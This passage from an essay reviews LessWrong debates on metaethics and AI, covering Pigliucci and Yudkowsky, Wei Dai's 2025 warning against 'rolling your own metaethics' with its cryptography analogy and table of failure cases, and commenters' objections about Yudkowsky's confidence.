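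A commenter called Ian suspected that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky disagreed less than Pigliucci thought, because Yudkowsky would agree that biology explains why humans care about morality and not about paperclips. Pigliucci didn't see how Yudkowsky could say that coherently. But since 2008 Yudkowsky had been separating what causes people to care from what makes an act right, so on this point Pigliucci was criticising a position that Yudkowsky didn't hold.

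Ian was more persuasive on the practical value of precision. He pointed out that anyone who tries to write "the greatest good for the greatest number" as an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, immediately finds that the slogan doesn't specify whether to maximise the average or the total. Pigliucci replied that "algorithm" in this broad sense only means being clear, and that the word adds "a patina of pseudo-rigor". Ian answered that trying to state an ethical theory this way keeps people's thinking honest, because it shows whether anyone could live by it.

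### Home-made cryptography

In November 2025 Wei Dai returned to the subject with *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics*. He had once interned in the cryptography department of a large software company, where he had to attack a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output should be unpredictable to anyone without its secret key. Somebody in another department had invented it for a product. Wei Dai had no experience with that kind of code-breaking, but he quickly found a way to predict the output, and the inventor abandoned it for an established method. Cryptographers see this so often that they warn one another never to "roll your own crypto".

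Philosophers have a harder time showing that an idea is broken. Usually they can only point to an unwelcome implication, which a determined enough believer will accept. They also have no standard library of trusted theories to use instead. Wei Dai therefore wanted people to be less confident, especially since many others hold incompatible views with equal conviction. He objected only to building something highly consequential on new metaethical ideas, not to the ideas themselves.

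In the comments he explained how a mistake could spoil an AI. The table sets out his examples.

| What the designers assume | What they build | What goes wrong if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| There are objective moral truths | An AI that tries to find and follow them | There are no such truths for it to follow |
| There are no objective moral truths | An AI that acts on human values | It aims at the wrong thing |
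| Moral claims can't be true or false, so people can't be wrong about their values | An AI that gives people no help in thinking about their values | People make moral errors that it could have helped them avoid |

This is a better answer to cousin_it than anyone gave in 2013. Judged by these examples, Yudkowsky avoided the third mistake, since he thought people could be badly wrong about morality. He was at greater risk of the second. But extrapolating people's values would give some protection, because if there are objective moral truths that people would accept after enough thought, the AI would act on them too. It would not protect against the mistake if people's reflection led them to other conclusions, or to no particular conclusion.

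One commenter asked what alternative people had to devising their own metaethics. Wei Dai suggested designing AI so that the outcome is acceptable under every plausible metaethical theory, or else working on metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy itself makes progress. Wei Dai added that if both look too hard, researchers should say so plainly to their employers and the public, and support a pause in AI development. Another commenter found it odd to warn people against devising their own metaethics and then recommend that they devise their own metaphilosophy. Wei Dai answered that people have put far less work into metaphilosophy, so there may still be an easy discovery to make.

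Others doubted the analogy with cryptography. Cryptographers can recommend methods that have survived years of attack, but no metaethical theory has a comparable record. Wei Dai replied that he was comparing people's tendency to be overconfident in both fields. That reply supports the warning, but it gives less support to the advice, since the inventor of the number generator had something safer to use. One sceptic predicted that people who took the warning seriously would go along with whoever was around them. A LessWrong comment linked to the warning as late as 8 January 2026.

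### Too confident about what?

In late 2025, Wei Dai applied the warning to Yudkowsky in another LessWrong thread, about the race to build Friendly AI. He wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, had been rolling its own metaethics, and that this was a bad idea even if the technical side of the problem had turned out fairly easy.

A commenter was surprised, having thought the warning was aimed at today's AI researchers. The commenter would have sent those researchers to Yudkowsky's metaethics posts, which got some things wrong but were still the best accessible foundation the commenter knew of. The commenter asked whether the mistake was to write about metaethics at all while doing technical research, to write those particular posts, or to move on before the problem was solved.

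Wei Dai answered that Yudkowsky "was too confident in his own metaethics", and to a lesser degree in his decision theory. He also thought it unwise for anyone to work on such problems against a deadline, intending to build the answer into an AI while most philosophers still reject it. Readers can assess that second point without interpreting the sequence, because it would apply equally to a plan to build an AI on Chappell's reading or Ord's summary.

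People can judge the plan to rely on the posts without agreeing about what the posts mean, but it's harder to judge how confident Yudkowsky was entitled to be. In support of the charge of overconfidence, Wei Dai cited *Morality Isn't Logical*, where he had said he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky's claim was. If Yudkowsky meant only RobbBB's three claims, respected philosophers agreed with him, and a designer who accepted those claims would still have nearly everything left to decide. If he also meant that human reasons for action have a coherent idealised form, he was claiming much more, on little evidence.

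Another commenter questioned why the opinion of most philosophers should count. Yudkowsky had long taught his readers to reject widely held beliefs, such as belief in God, when the evidence was against them. The commenter asked what Wei Dai would say to someone who thought academic philosophy was too broken to be worth consulting. The commenter also asked whether a person might reach the right theory and convince a narrower group of philosophers first.

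The same commenter noticed a difficulty with this defence, since showing that other people are wrong doesn't show that one is right. Yudkowsky rejected other people's hope for an argument that would move every possible mind, and he had a physical argument for doing so. But his account of what "right" names is his own theory and needs separate support.
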